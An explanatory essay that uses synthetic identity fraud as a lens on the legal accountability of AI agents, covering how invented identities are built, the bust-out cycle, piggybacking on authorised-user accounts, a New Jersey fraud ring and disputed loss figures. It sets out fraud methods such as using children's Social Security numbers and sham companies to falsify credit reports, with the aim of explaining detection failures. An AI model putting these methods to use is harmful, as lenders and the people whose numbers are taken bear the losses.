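# What synthetic identity fraud teaches about holding AI agents legally accountable

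## What is a synthetic identity, and what does it mean to bind an AI agent to someone?

A synthetic identity is an invented person whom lenders and payment companies accept as a customer. Fraudsters build one from real and made-up details, or from made-up details alone, and use it to borrow, open accounts or escape a bad credit history. The practice is older than the internet, but it suits an economy in which lenders seldom meet applicants and rely on credit files instead.

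AI agents raise a similar problem. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as buying goods, making contracts or running code, with little human supervision. When an agent does damage, the victim needs a person or firm to hold responsible, because the law does not let software own anything a court could seize. Many proposals for governing agents therefore start with a binding, which is a recorded link between an agent and its principal, the person or firm it acts for. It is an open question whether such a record would lead to anyone who can be held responsible for the agent, and lenders' experience with invented customers is directly relevant to it.

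### Invented customers

A synthetic identity, taken as a whole, matches no real person, but it may include a real Social Security number. The US government issues these nine-digit numbers to track earnings and benefits, and American businesses use them as a general identifier. The number typically belongs to a child, an elderly person or someone homeless, who seldom checks a credit report. *Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019), a white paper from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, gives the example of Sam, a 30-year-old copywriter, married with two children. Sam's name and date of birth are fictitious, his address is a post office box, and his Social Security number belongs to a five-year-old whose details leaked in a data breach. The paper contrasts this with traditional identity fraud, in which the fraudster pretends to be another real person and spends that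 person's credit. That victim loses money directly, so the fraud tends to come to light fairly quickly.

Specialists disagreed for years about what to count as synthetic identity fraud. In autumn 2020 the Federal Reserve brought 12 of them together to agree on a definition. They defined it, in the Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud Defined*, as the use of a combination of personal details to "fabricate a person or entity in order to commit a dishonest act" for gain. The words "or entity" include invented companies, which matters because firms will be the principals of many agents. The term "dishonest act" covers more than theft. Some people use a synthetic identity to hide an old debt, to get a job, or to get a flat or an electricity account that they fully intend to pay for. Others use one to launder money or avoid legal responsibilities.

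The Federal Reserve's *How Is a Synthetic Identity Created?*, part of a toolkit for the payments industry, describes three methods. Fabrication uses an invented name, birth date and Social Security number. Manipulation changes part of a real identity, as when someone keeps his own name and birth date but alters a few digits of his Social Security number. Compilation mixes real and false details, such as a genuine number and an invented name. Sam is a compiled identity. The method affects whom an investigator might find. A fabricated identity leads to nobody, a manipulated one may lead close to the fraudster, and a compiled one can lead to an innocent stranger, such as the child whose number Sam uses.

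### Agents and the people around them

NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes AI agents as software systems that "use data and algorithms to autonomously perform tasks", a definition that would also cover a lot of older software. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, are more precise about what is new. The human user sets the goal, and the agent chooses how to pursue it, changes its approach as information comes in, can recruit other AI systems, and acts directly on outside systems, for example by making a payment. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (2025) gives the everyday example of an agent that browses the web for its user, compares prices, picks the items and completes the checkout. The user wanted the goods but did not choose the shop or fill in the order form, and may learn which shop the agent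 used from a bank statement.

Several parties might have to answer for what such an agent does. Reed and colleagues distinguish the developer, who creates and trains the underlying model, the deployer, who adapts it to a particular purpose, the user, who puts it to work and may be a consumer or a regulated firm such as a bank, and the recipient, who experiences the result without having helped produce it. Developers know their models' weaknesses but not how people will use the models. Deployers are often smaller and less expert, yet they customise the model for the settings where harm happens. Users understand their own plans best but may know nothing of faults introduced by the developer or deployer. These terms differ from those in the EU's AI Act, which calls the developer a "provider" and the user a "deployer". An owner might also have to answer for an agent, since somebody can own the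 computer on which an agent runs, or shares in a company that an agent manages, without ever having given the agent a task.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines the user as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI, so a chatbot that consults a specialist medical agent becomes that agent's user. Finding a defendant therefore means tracing the requests back to a person or a firm. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), by He, Shan and colleagues, who built China's national identity system for agents, defines a legal principal as the natural person or legal entity that bears legal responsibility for an agent's actions. That definition assumes we already know who is responsible, which is a hard question because the party an agent acts for and the party a court would hold responsible can be different.

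### Four separate jobs

Discussions of "agent identity" often merge four jobs. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a paper that invites comment on a planned project, lists three of them: identification, authentication and authorization. Roughly, these establish which agent this is, whether it really is that one, and what it may do. A system can do all three correctly without anyone knowing who owns the agent, so binding the agent to someone is a separate, fourth job.

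Identity proofing means checking that the identity a principal claims exists and belongs to that principal. For human applicants, NIST divides the work into resolution, which narrows the claim to one individual; validation, which tests the evidence; and verification, which confirms that the applicant is that individual. Banks do a version of this in the know-your-customer (KYC) checks that financial firms must make before they serve anyone. If a bank opens an account for Sam, its identity proofing has failed.

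Attribution traces an action to an agent, and the agent to a definite person or firm. Imposing liability is a legal decision about what that person or firm owes, which may be nothing. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, point out that nobody can assess a human's negligence before establishing which agent acted and who sent it. But even perfect attribution may identify a principal who took every sensible precaution.

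Engineers and lawyers use the word "accountability" for different parts of binding an agent to someone. In a post about its agent project, NIST treats accountability as verifying the identity and permissions of whoever attempts a transaction. By that standard, an agent is accountable if it holds a valid credential, meaning a digitally signed statement that others can check. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who bears legal responsibility for it or whether anyone validly granted the authority. They have a reason to stress this gap, since they are promoting a registry of their own design, but the gap is real because nobody designed those protocols to identify a defendant.

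### From an order to a payment

Suppose an AI agent orders six laptops from an online shop on thirty days' credit, for delivery to a parcel locker. The shop sends the laptops, and after thirty days nobody has paid.

To get its money, the shop must connect the order to one agent, perhaps through a digital signature on the order, and then connect that agent to a principal through whatever record binds the two. He and colleagues treat these as separate links that need separate evidence, and leave it to a legal proceeding to join them. The shop also needs a way to make the principal pay, or to have the principal punished if the order was a crime.

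Any of these links can fail while the others hold. The order may carry no signature, so the shop cannot tell which agent placed it. The binding may name Sam, which leaves the shop with a complete file but no one to sue. Or it may name a real man who passed every identity check but lent his name for a fee and never controlled the agent. This man is a straw principal, and He and colleagues accept that a trace can end at one, so it identifies a definite person but not necessarily the responsible one.

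They argue that supervising agents more closely does not repair a broken link, because you can watch an anonymous actor closely and still have nobody to sue. A bad reputation may help the next shop avoid the actor, but it doesn't compensate anyone for the lost laptops, and no preventive measure stops everything. This argument is persuasive for harms that end in court, and they apply it only to those. But plenty of commerce works without the chain. For example, a shop that requires payment before dispatch has little need to know who the customer is.

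The link to payment depends partly on which legal rule applies:

- Negligence is a failure to use the care that reasonably prudent people would use in similar circumstances, by the definition in the Ninth Circuit's *6.3 FELA—Negligence Defined*, a model instruction for American juries.
- Vicarious liability makes one person answer for a wrong that another committed, as an employer does for an employee, even when the employer is not at fault, as Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, explains for English law.
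- Strict liability makes the person responsible for a danger pay for the damage it causes regardless of fault, according to the Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law's *Strict Liability*.
- Limited liability means that a company's owners can lose the value of their shares but do not owe the company's debts, in the account that Business Wales, the Welsh Government's advice service, gives to new firms.

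If the principal is a company with an empty bank account, the shop can win its case and collect nothing, because limited liability shields even rich shareholders from the company's debts. Individuals can be out of reach too. Arbel and colleagues mention principals who are dead, outside the court's jurisdiction, difficult to locate, or judgment-proof (unable to pay the damages a court awards).

### What the two cases have in common

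A lender that approves a loan to Sam and a shop that ships laptops to Sam's agent make the same mistake. Both rely on a record that stands in for a person they rarely see. If the comparison holds, the ways synthetic identities got past lenders should give some warning of how bindings between agents and principals will fail.

In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) describe human identity as a legal construct. The Qin imposed surnames in the 4th century BCE to make taxation easier. In ancient Athens, only citizens, meaning native men properly registered in their father's village unit, could own land or ask a court to enforce a contract. Hadfield and Koh add that modern credit rating agencies could not function without legal identity and registration, and they found that AI agents had no equivalent in 2025.

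Synthetic identity fraud starts with a credit record for a person who does not exist. An American credit bureau opens a file when a lender first inquires about an unknown applicant, even if the lender rejects the application, and the Federal Reserve notes that this file becomes the synthetic identity's "proof" of existence. Arbel and colleagues compare tying AI agents to humans with know-your-customer (KYC) checks in banking. The comparison is apt but not wholly reassuring, because fraudsters have opened bank accounts for synthetic identities despite these checks.

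Criminals' use of AI to forge identities is a different problem. Arbel and colleagues observe that criminals already use language models to impersonate people and trusted businesses and defraud the elderly. The victims' difficulty is spotting the fake. But the agent that ordered the laptops may disclose that it is software, and even a perfect detector of cloned voices would not help the shop find out who owes it the money.

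In some respects, identifying who is behind an agent looks harder than identifying a borrower. Honest borrowers want accurate credit files because a good file helps them get a loan. Honest users of agents have less to gain from accurate records. Arbel and colleagues argue that everyone who makes or uses an agent runs some risk of liability, and so would prefer, other things being equal, that its actions were hard to trace. Starting another copy of an agent is also far easier than stealing an identity or setting up a company. And a lender at least decides how much to lend, whereas a bystander harmed by an agent has agreed to nothing.

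The fraud is a poor guide in other respects. It is deliberate, whereas much of the damage agents do is likely to be accidental. Also, when a well-known airline or bank openly runs the agent that made the error, the principal is known and the dispute is about fault.

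## How did synthetic identities get past lenders and payment companies?

Lenders did check people like Sam. They asked a credit bureau, a company that collects records of people's borrowing, for his credit history, and the bureau sent whatever other lenders had reported. A patient fraudster could supply most of that information himself.

The Federal Reserve's 2019 white paper divides the fraud into five steps. The fraudster creates an identity, applies for credit in its name, keeps applying until a lender approves, quickly builds a good credit history, and then borrows as much as possible and disappears. Lenders normally lose money only at the last step, because the fraudster pays the bills until then.

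### From first application to default

The dates and sums in this example are illustrative. In March 2019 the fraudster applies online for a credit card in Sam's name. The lender sends an inquiry to a credit bureau, learns that Sam has no credit history, and turns him down. But the inquiry leads the bureau to open a file on him. Two more lenders refuse him in April and May. In June a lender that specialises in risky customers gives him a card with a $300 limit.

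The fraudster then cultivates the identity by using credit lightly and repaying it on time. He charges a phone bill to Sam's card every month and clears the balance. In February 2020 he also pays a stranger to add Sam to a credit card account that she has held for ten years without a late payment. This practice, called piggybacking, adds the account's ten-year history to Sam's file. By the summer, ordinary banks are offering Sam limits of $2,000 and $5,000. He keeps paying and asks for more credit, and by September 2021 he has four cards with a combined limit of $45,000. The largest limit is $20,000. *Financial Institutions Lose Tens of Millions of Dollars to Synthetic Identity Fraud* (2017), an assessment by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, gives a credit line of that size as an example of what criminals aim for.

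In October the fraudster spends two weeks on the bust-out, which means borrowing the maximum on an identity with a good record and then disappearing. He buys electronics and gold to resell, and pays nothing more. His earlier repayments cost him little, because they covered things he had bought for himself. (The Federal Reserve describes some fraudsters who empty the same credit line twice, for instance by reporting identity theft so that the bank removes the first round of charges.) The banks send letters to a post office box and write off the $45,000 in spring 2022. The child whose number Sam used is by then about eight, and may first hear of Sam in 2032, when a student lender finds someone else's defaults under that number.

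### A file opened by a refusal

The application that the lender refused in March still helped the fraudster, because it created a credit file with a name, a birth date and a Social Security number, which the next lender to check would find.

When someone without a credit file applies for credit, a bureau opens one, even if the lender turns the applicant down. The Federal Reserve's *Allure of a Synthetic to a Fraudster*, another part of its toolkit for the payments industry, traces this practice to the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the main US law on credit records. It interprets the Act as requiring bureaus to create a profile for any applicant who lacks one. Whether or not the Act requires this, the practice helps honest people who start without a file, such as 18-year-olds and new immigrants. The problem was that later lenders took the file as evidence that the person existed, when the bureau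 had opened it only because someone had applied for credit under that name.

Credit bureaus had little to check a new name against. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Key Dimensions and Processes in the U.S. Credit Reporting System* (2012), each of the three largest bureaus held files on more than 200 million adults, and about 10,000 firms sent in data on over 1.3 billion accounts a month. The bureaus had to match each item to a file by name, address and similar details, with no objective outside source to settle doubtful cases. This kind of matching can catch details that contradict an existing file, but it does badly with an entirely new identity because there is no earlier information to contradict.

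This also helps explain why bureaus and lenders generally presumed, according to the Federal Reserve, that whoever first established credit under a Social Security number was its valid holder. The presumption is right for most people, and it spares millions of young borrowers from having to provide further proof of identity. But when a fraudster uses a number first, the real holder comes under suspicion and must prove her identity and get the fraudster's debts removed from her record. She generally does not owe the money, though she may have to pay a lawyer. The Federal Reserve also mentions refused disability benefits, rejected tax returns and errors in health records.

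Banks also had to make their own checks. US rules require a bank to collect at least a full name, a date of birth and a Social Security number (or passport details from a non-resident), and to verify the customer's identity as far as is reasonable and practical. The Federal Reserve found that synthetic identities often passed these checks. Institutions relied on a few documents that are easy to fabricate, and tended not to re-examine an identity after opening the account. FinCEN did not establish how many banks relied on credit checks alone to meet the rules. Those that did were reasoning in a circle, since they trusted a file that the bureau had opened because a lender had asked about Sam.

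### A number that identifies but does not prove

The Social Security number, assigned since 1936, works well as an identifier. Most Americans have one and keep it for life, so a credit bureau can use it to connect a car loan in Ohio with a credit card in Texas.

A Social Security number fails as proof of identity because the holder has to give it to employers, banks and public agencies, and anyone who sees it can repeat it. She usually cannot change a leaked number, because the Social Security Administration generally assigns each person only one. It makes exceptions only in special circumstances, such as identity theft that continues to harm the victim, according to its page *What is Social Security Number (SSN) Randomization?* Until 2020, lenders needed the holder's handwritten signature to ask the administration whether a number matched a name and birth date.

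Lenders also could not treat every mismatch as fraud. For *20 Million Americans Have Multiple Social Security Numbers Associated With Their Name*, ID Analytics, a company that sells fraud detection, examined more than 280 million Social Security numbers and found that 6.1 percent of Americans had at least two attached to their names. It attributed most of the duplicates to typing errors.

Until 2011, lenders could tell from a Social Security number whether the government had issued it yet and, if so, where and roughly when. The first three digits reflected the state from which the holder had applied. The next two, the group number, followed a known order, and the Social Security Administration kept a public list of the groups it had reached. An unissued number was a strong warning sign, as was a recently issued number on an application from a 50-year-old.

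On 25 June 2011 the Social Security Administration began assigning new numbers at random. The old pattern had made it easier to reconstruct a real person's number from public information, and some states had a limited supply of numbers left to issue. But numbers issued after the change no longer showed where or when they were issued. This made it much harder to tell a new number from one that had never been issued, and so harder to spot invented identities.

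ID Analytics reported in 2017 that the quantity of new Social Security numbers on credit and other applications had more than doubled since the switch to random numbers in June 2011, and thought invented identities were the likely cause. They may explain part of the increase, but every adult immigrant who received a first number after the switch also has a random one, so some increase was bound to happen without fraud. An earlier ID Analytics study, described in Dark Reading's *Synthetic Identity Fraud A Fast-Growing Category*, found that the number of synthetic identities was falling, although the remaining ones were riskier.

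Children's numbers suited the fraud particularly well. A child's number has usually never appeared in a credit file, so the fraudster becomes its first user and benefits from the presumption. Nobody is likely to look for a file until the child is an adult. A child who was five in 2019, like the one in Sam's case, also received a number after random assignment began, so a lender could not tell from its digits that it was far too new for a man of 30.

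*Sayreville man among four people charged with credit card 'bust out' scheme* reports a later New Jersey case in which prosecutors alleged in court that the defendants used this method, taking the names and numbers of minors and changing the birth dates to make them look like adults.

### Borrowed histories

Piggybacking grew out of a rule meant to protect married women. *Credit Where None is Due?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010), a Federal Reserve staff paper, describes how women in the 1970s complained that they could not get credit because lenders had reported joint accounts only under their husbands' names. Since 1975, a Federal Reserve regulation has required lenders to report an account for both spouses when one of them is an authorised user, meaning someone who may spend on the account without owing the debt. Lenders must also consider the account when that spouse applies for credit.

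In practice lenders generally reported every authorised user and did not mark which ones were spouses. Credit-scoring companies could not tell spouses from strangers, so they traditionally counted the account for both. A new user also inherited the account's full history, however recently she had joined. In 2007 firms began selling authorised-user status. They found cardholders willing to add a customer in return for part of the fee, and the customer never received a card or the account number.

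Avery and colleagues simulated the effect with a scoring model that Federal Reserve staff had built from a national sample of about 300,000 credit records. The potential gains were large, particularly for people with short or thin credit files, which is the kind of file a newly invented person has. The simulation covered ordinary borrowers with weak credit rather than fraudsters, but a scoring model calculates scores the same way for both.

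More than a third of people with scoreable records had at least one authorised-user account, so ignoring these accounts would have affected many honest people. Yet when Avery and colleagues rebuilt their model without them, scores changed little and its predictions became only slightly worse. This suggests that the accounts gave lenders very little information while leaving an opening for fraud. Lenders could not ignore them all, because the regulation still required them to consider a spouse's account. Fair Isaac, which produces the widely used FICO score, had by then revised its model to give authorised-user accounts less weight.

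Fraudsters sometimes used an existing synthetic identity, instead of a real cardholder, to make a new one look credible. The Federal Reserve (2020) describes them attaching new synthetic identities to accounts that belonged to older ones, which it calls "sleepers".

### How much did lenders miss?

Several figures in the Federal Reserve's 2019 paper came from ID Analytics. The company estimated that traditional fraud models missed 85 to 95 percent of the applicants it identified as synthetic. Nearly 40 percent of synthetic identities used a randomly assigned Social Security number, nearly half used piggybacking to build credit, and more than half of the fraudsters applied online. These estimates describe American lending in the late 2010s, before electronic checks of Social Security numbers, so they may not reflect lending today.

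These figures also came from ID Analytics, which had a commercial interest in showing that other companies' models had a high miss rate. Help Net Security's *ID Analytics introduces solution to address multifaceted synthetic fraud challenges* reports the launch of two of the company's products, one of which had found nearly three times as many risky consumers as a traditional credit model in a trial at a large financial institution.

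The miss rate also has a more basic weakness, because nobody has a list of invented people to test a model against. If ID Analytics used its own suspects as the standard, any honest customer it wrongly suspected would count as a miss by the traditional model. The general finding is still believable, because traditional models looked for signs of a thief using a real person's account, and Sam's file contains none. If the piggybacking estimate is roughly right, a lender who looked only for borrowed histories would also have missed about half of the problem.

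### The New Jersey ring

On 5 February 2013 federal agents arrested 13 people, and the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Jersey announced bank fraud charges against 18. Its announcement, *Eighteen People Charged In International, $200 Million Credit Card Fraud Scam*, described a scheme with more than 7,000 invented identities and over 25,000 credit cards. According to prosecutors, the defendants would invent a person ("make up"), inflate that person's credit record ("pump up"), then borrow and never repay ("run up").

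The ring kept more than 1,800 mailing addresses, including houses, flats and post office boxes. It spent millions of dollars on the addresses and on running credit reports for its invented people. According to the Federal Reserve, members obtained thousands of low-limit credit cards and raised the limits by making small purchases and regular payments. They also placed classified advertisements offering to pay cardholders to add the identities to their accounts.

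Sham companies were at the centre of the scheme. The Federal Reserve counts 80 of them, with little or no legitimate business. They served the ring in two ways:

- As lenders or employers on paper, they sent the credit bureaus false reports about the invented people, including payments that nobody had made and accounts with backdated openings. The big bureaus told the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau that they ran background checks on firms before accepting their data, but these companies got through.
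- As shops on paper, they opened accounts with merchant processors, the payment companies that supply card terminals and pass on the money. Members ran the fraudulent cards through the terminals without selling anything, and withdrew the proceeds or wired them abroad.

Several real jewellery shops in the Jersey City area also helped by putting through sham sales and splitting the money. When processors noticed fraud and closed an account, the ring created another company and applied for another terminal. The processors could not recognise the same people under a new company name.

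Prosecutors confirmed losses of more than $200 million, or roughly $8,000 a card and almost $29,000 for each invented person. Some industry experts guessed the real figure was close to $1 billion. Investigators traced $60 million through 169 bank accounts. The defendants had withdrawn much of it in cash, and investigators found about $70,000 in one defendant's oven. It is unclear how long the scheme lasted. The Federal Reserve puts it at over ten years, while American Banker's *Credit Card Crime Ring Stole $200 Million, Prosecutors Say* reports that the US Attorney dated the start to "2007 or earlier".

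The case also shows that random assignment cannot fully explain how synthetic identities got past lenders. According to the Federal Reserve, the ring combined false personal details with unissued Social Security numbers, and it had been operating for at least four years before random assignment began in June 2011. During that time, an unissued number was supposed to be a strong warning. Either many lenders did not check for it or they approved the cards anyway.

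Lenders have "limited recourse in tracing the perpetrators" because the identity was never real, according to the Federal Reserve's press release for its white paper, Federal Reserve (2019). In New Jersey the authorities did find the perpetrators, since real people had to collect the cards and bank the money. But the FBI and other agencies took 18 months to bring the charges, and the prosecutions ran for years afterward. One defendant, Habib Chaudhry, was a fugitive for nearly four years before his arrest in January 2017, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey.

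It took time to establish even who led the scheme. At the news conference in 2013, the US Attorney named Babar Qureshi and Muhammad Shafiq as leaders. Yet the longest sentence mentioned in the prosecutors' releases, 80 months, went to Tahir Lodhi, who was not among the 18 people charged that day. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey's *Leader Of International, $200 Million Credit Card Fraud Scam Sentenced* says that he directed other members in fabricating the identities. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey's *Two Men Sentenced To Prison In International $200 Million Credit Card Fraud* says that a judge sentenced the last two of 22 defendants in January 2018, one to six months and the other to a year. The fines in those three cases came to $36,000, and one of the men also had to forfeit $270,000. Nothing in these releases suggests that the banks recovered most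 of the money they had lent to the fabricated identities.

### Nobody to complain

Four of the faults that let synthetic identities through have little to do with credit itself. Asking for a record was enough to create one. The identifier never changed, and too many people knew it. A newcomer could take on somebody else's reputation. And although fraud usually comes to light when a victim complains, this fraud often had no victim who knew about it.

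The other three probably continued mainly because nobody complained. A thief with a real person's card has to spend quickly, before the bank freezes it, while Sam's inventor could take two and a half years.

The institutions were slow to adjust to this. In February 2017, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, convened 14 experts. According to GAO's *Highlights of a Forum* (2017), they observed that public and private bodies still tended to look for synthetic identities with traditional methods such as reports from victims. They suggested searching instead for connections between accounts, such as several supposedly unrelated customers with the same phone number. That would have been a promising way to find a ring whose 7,000 customers shared 1,800 addresses.

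Law enforcement officials told FinCEN that they did not typically pursue synthetic identity fraud, because a financial institution was the only victim. The institutions often did not know they were victims, because a bust-out looks much like a default by a customer who has run out of money. FinCEN found that a single bank had filed 87 percent of the 9,288 suspicious activity reports from 2015 and 2016 that mentioned synthetic identities. It concluded that most banks were either failing to recognise the fraud or not reporting it.

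## How much money has been lost, and how reliable are the figures?

Banks that mistook invented customers for ordinary defaulters could not measure their losses from synthetic identity fraud. Estimates for the United States range from tens of millions of dollars to $40 billion a year, partly because people quote exposure, loss and full cost as if they were the same thing. The estimates show that the fraud is large and has gone on for many years, but its size is very uncertain, and it is unclear whether it is growing or shrinking.

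### Exposure, loss and full cost

Exposure is the credit suspected synthetic identities can draw on. A loss is money a lender has lent and written off. Full cost is the loss plus the expense of dealing with the fraud.

Just before his bust-out, Sam accounted for $45,000 of his banks' exposure but none of their losses. When the banks wrote off the money, their losses rose by $45,000, and their exposure to him fell to zero because he had no open accounts left. So a fall in exposure can mean that the fraudsters have already taken the money.

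Suppose a bank's software flags 100 credit card customers as probably synthetic, each with a $10,000 limit. Over the next year, 30 of them borrow to the limit and vanish, as do eight invented customers with the same limit whom the software missed. The bank writes off $380,000, but its staff recognise only ten of the 38 cases as fraud and record the rest as ordinary bad debt. The bank also spends $30,000 chasing people who do not exist, and loses $70,000 on extra checks and from turning away honest applicants.

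| What the bank reports | Amount |
|---|---|
| Exposure on the 100 flagged cards | $1,000,000 |
| Full cost | $480,000 |
| Charge-offs (debts written off) on all invented customers | $380,000 |
| Charge-offs recorded as fraud | $100,000 |

All four figures are correct, and the largest is ten times the smallest. The bank can calculate only the first and the last, because it does not know about the other 28 cases. It also does not know how many of the 70 flagged customers who kept paying are real people.

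### Estimates that do not fit together

The loss figure in the Federal Reserve's 2019 white paper came from Auriemma, a consultancy that advises lenders. Auriemma estimated that synthetic identities cost US lenders $6 billion in 2016, or 20 percent of their credit losses, at an average of about $15,000 a case. That works out to about 400,000 cases.

The press often quotes a much higher range, $20 billion to $40 billion a year. BIIA's *Equifax flagged a new type of fraud that's slipping past every lender*, an article on a trade association's website, credits the range only to "industry estimates". Nobody can check these estimates without knowing who made them or which kinds of fraud they included.

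TransUnion, one of the three big American credit bureaus, regularly publishes figures for exposure rather than losses. TransUnion (2023) defined exposure as the total credit that synthetic identities can use across car loans, bank credit cards, store cards and unsecured personal loans. TransUnion's *Canada 2025 H1 Omnichannel Fraud Report* (2025) put it at $3.3 billion at the end of 2024, the highest since the company first measured it in 2009.

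If $3.3 billion was the highest level since 2009, exposure in 2016 must have been lower. For lenders to lose $6 billion that year, fraudsters would have had to empty and replace every suspected account almost twice. For lenders to lose $20 billion a year, fraudsters would have to empty and replace them all every two months. Sam took more than two years to mature, so neither pace is plausible. If a typical account lasted three years, exposure of about $3 billion would imply losses of very roughly $1 billion a year on these four kinds of credit.

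The higher estimates can't all describe the same losses, but they could still be right if they include mortgages, business loans, phone contracts or government benefits, or if TransUnion fails to detect most synthetic identities.

Some reports describe exposure as loss. CyberInsider's *Synthetic identity fraud exposes US lenders to $3.3B in losses, TransUnion warns* said that fake identities had "cost" lenders over $3.3 billion in 2024. *TU -Credit Washing And Synthetic Hit All Time High*, a post on the industry blog Frank on Fraud, said that car lenders "lost" $2.1 billion that year, which was TransUnion's figure for their exposure.

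### Has exposure fallen?

*Synthetic identities leave US lenders with $2.4 billion in fraud exposure* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites TransUnion's October 2026 report, which put exposure at $2.4 billion at the end of June 2026. That looks like a 27 percent fall in eighteen months from the $3.3 billion at the end of 2024.

The two figures are not quite comparable, because TransUnion has since lowered the earlier one. The company still used $3.3 billion in a September 2025 press release, which Financial IT's *TransUnion Research Highlights Power of Public Data* (2025) reproduced. A month later, TransUnion's *Digital Identity Risk Accelerates Fraud Losses* (2025) gave lower figures for past years, and its *The Impersonation Epidemic Drives Costly Fraud Attacks* (2026) gave a reduced figure of $3.1 billion for the end of 2024. The original figure for June 2024 appears in ABA Banking Journal's *Report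 finds lenders increasingly targeted by fake identity scams* (2024).

| Date | Exposure as first published | Exposure as later revised |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | nearly $3.0 billion | $2.7 billion |
| June 2024 | $3.2 billion | $3.0 billion |
| December 2024 | $3.3 billion | $3.1 billion |
| June 2025 | $2.7 billion | |
| December 2025 | $2.6 billion | |
| June 2026 | $2.4 billion | |

The fall is about 23 percent when measured from the revised figure, and that would change if TransUnion revised its 2024 figure again. The safest comparison uses two figures from the same edition. In the spring 2026 edition, exposure fell about 16 percent during 2025, from $3.1 billion to $2.6 billion.

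TransUnion calls its formula proprietary and does not explain the revision in its notes on method. The revision seems to have affected credit cards most. For June 2023, the company left exposure on car loans at $1.8 billion but cut the figure for bank cards from $994 million to less than $830 million. This revision is about as large as a typical year's change in the total, so small movements deserve little weight.

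Even a genuine fall in exposure could have several causes. One is less fraud, which has some support in data from SentiLink, a company that sells fraud detection. Its *What 170M+ Applications Tell Us About Fraud in 2026* (2026) found that the share of applications involving synthetic identities fell during the first half of 2026 and was lower than a year earlier. However, the share stayed within the 0.5 to 0.9 percent range found in every previous SentiLink report.

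LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which also sells fraud detection, found the opposite. According to Insurance Journal's *LexisNexis* (2026), 11 percent of the frauds it recorded in 2025 involved a synthetic identity, an eight-fold global increase on 2024. This does not directly contradict the other two companies, because the figure covers online transactions worldwide and measures a share of all fraud, which can rise simply because other frauds become less common. The eight-fold jump could also come from a change in how the company classifies fraud.

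Exposure would also fall if banks offered smaller limits or made fewer loans, even if the number of invented people stayed the same. Car loans accounted for about $400 million of the $500 million fall during 2025, so a change in car lending alone could explain most of it. Bust-outs could also have lowered the figure, because TransUnion's *What Is Synthetic Identity Fraud* describes it as covering open accounts, and an account that a lender has written off and closed would no longer be counted.

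TransUnion suggests that fraudsters may be moving to less prepared industries such as healthcare, education and telecommunications, which its series does not cover. It also argues that AI has made convincing identities and documents much easier to produce. If so, some of the fall may be due to its model missing better fakes. The series does not show whether the fall comes from any of these causes or from a real decline in fraud.

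### Evidence from car loans

TransUnion put car loans at $1.5 billion of the $2.4 billion exposure in June 2026, as Pogorelec reports. A new credit card might start with a limit of $300, as Sam's did, but a car loan puts the whole price of the car at risk on the first day, and the fraudster can drive it away.

Actual losses on car loans are also high. TransUnion's *Auto Fraud Losses Higher Among Those in Traditionally Better Risk Tiers* (2025) found that fraud-related charge-offs were much higher on car loans than on other consumer credit. But these charge-offs appear to include more than synthetic identity fraud, because TransUnion discusses it together with credit washing, in which borrowers falsely report identity theft to get genuine debts removed from their files. The charge-offs therefore can't be used to estimate losses from synthetic identities alone.

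Equifax, another of the big bureaus, tested whether a high score on its synthetic identity model predicts missed payments. Its *Synthetic Identity Fraud Trends in the Automotive Industry* (2026) looked at car loans to "SuperPrime" borrowers, those with the best credit scores. Among accounts with a low synthetic risk score, 0.3 percent were at least 90 days behind on payments, compared with 7.9 percent of those with a high score, about 26 times the rate. Among borrowers who fell behind, the high-risk ones also owed $4,400 more on average than the low-risk ones.

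TransUnion's *How to Tell Which Customers You Can Trust* reports a similar result, with super prime synthetic identities 12.5 times more likely to default than other borrowers. Most people with excellent credit records pay their car loans, so gaps this wide suggest that both models have identified unusually risky borrowers. Some of them could be people who use their own names and never intend to repay.

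The Equifax result also shows why exposure is a poor guide to loss. About 92 percent of the high-risk accounts were not seriously behind on payments. Some may belong to patient fraudsters, but others probably belong to honest people whom the model wrongly flagged, and an exposure total based on such a score would include their loans too.

### Losses that look like bad debt

According to TransUnion's *Synthetic Identity Fraud Part One*, a lender that mistakes a bust-out for an ordinary default tends to spend money pursuing someone who does not exist. It then records the loss as bad debt, so its fraud team never learns of the case.

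The mistake also affects later decisions. A lender trains its models on past cases, so if it has labelled Sam an unlucky borrower, the models learn to treat similar applicants as credit risks, even though Sam never existed. The lender then underestimates its losses from synthetic identities and has less reason to spend money looking for them. A shop could make the same mistake by recording an AI agent's unpaid order as a late payment when the agent had no real principal.

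A victim's complaint seldom corrects the record, because the bank has already written off the debt by the time the child whose number Sam uses finds out about him.

Surveys have the same problem. In a 2025 TransUnion survey of 200 US business leaders, 24 percent named synthetic identity fraud as their leading source of fraud losses. But executives can only report what their companies have recorded as fraud, or guess at the rest.

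Definitions add to the uncertainty. Auriemma made its estimate for 2016, four years before the Federal Reserve's experts agreed on a definition of synthetic identity fraud. TransUnion now uses almost the same words as the Federal Reserve, but some losses are still hard to classify. For example, a man who changes two digits of his Social Security number to hide an old bankruptcy, then loses his job and defaults, fits the definition. Analysts have to judge whether to attribute the loss to fraud or to unemployment, so two careful analysts could reach different totals from the same accounts.

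### Who does the counting

Most of the recent figures come from companies that sell fraud detection products. *TransUnion adds synthetic identity fraud, credit washing risk scores* (McConvey, 2026) reported the launch of new TransUnion products for lenders in October 2026, the same month as the company's report on exposure. Equifax (2026) announced an improved detection product in January, about six weeks before it published its figures on car loans. Almost nobody else has the data, but these companies gain when lenders are worried. TransUnion's falling figures therefore deserve a little more trust than rising ones would, because a decline gives lenders less reason to buy its products.

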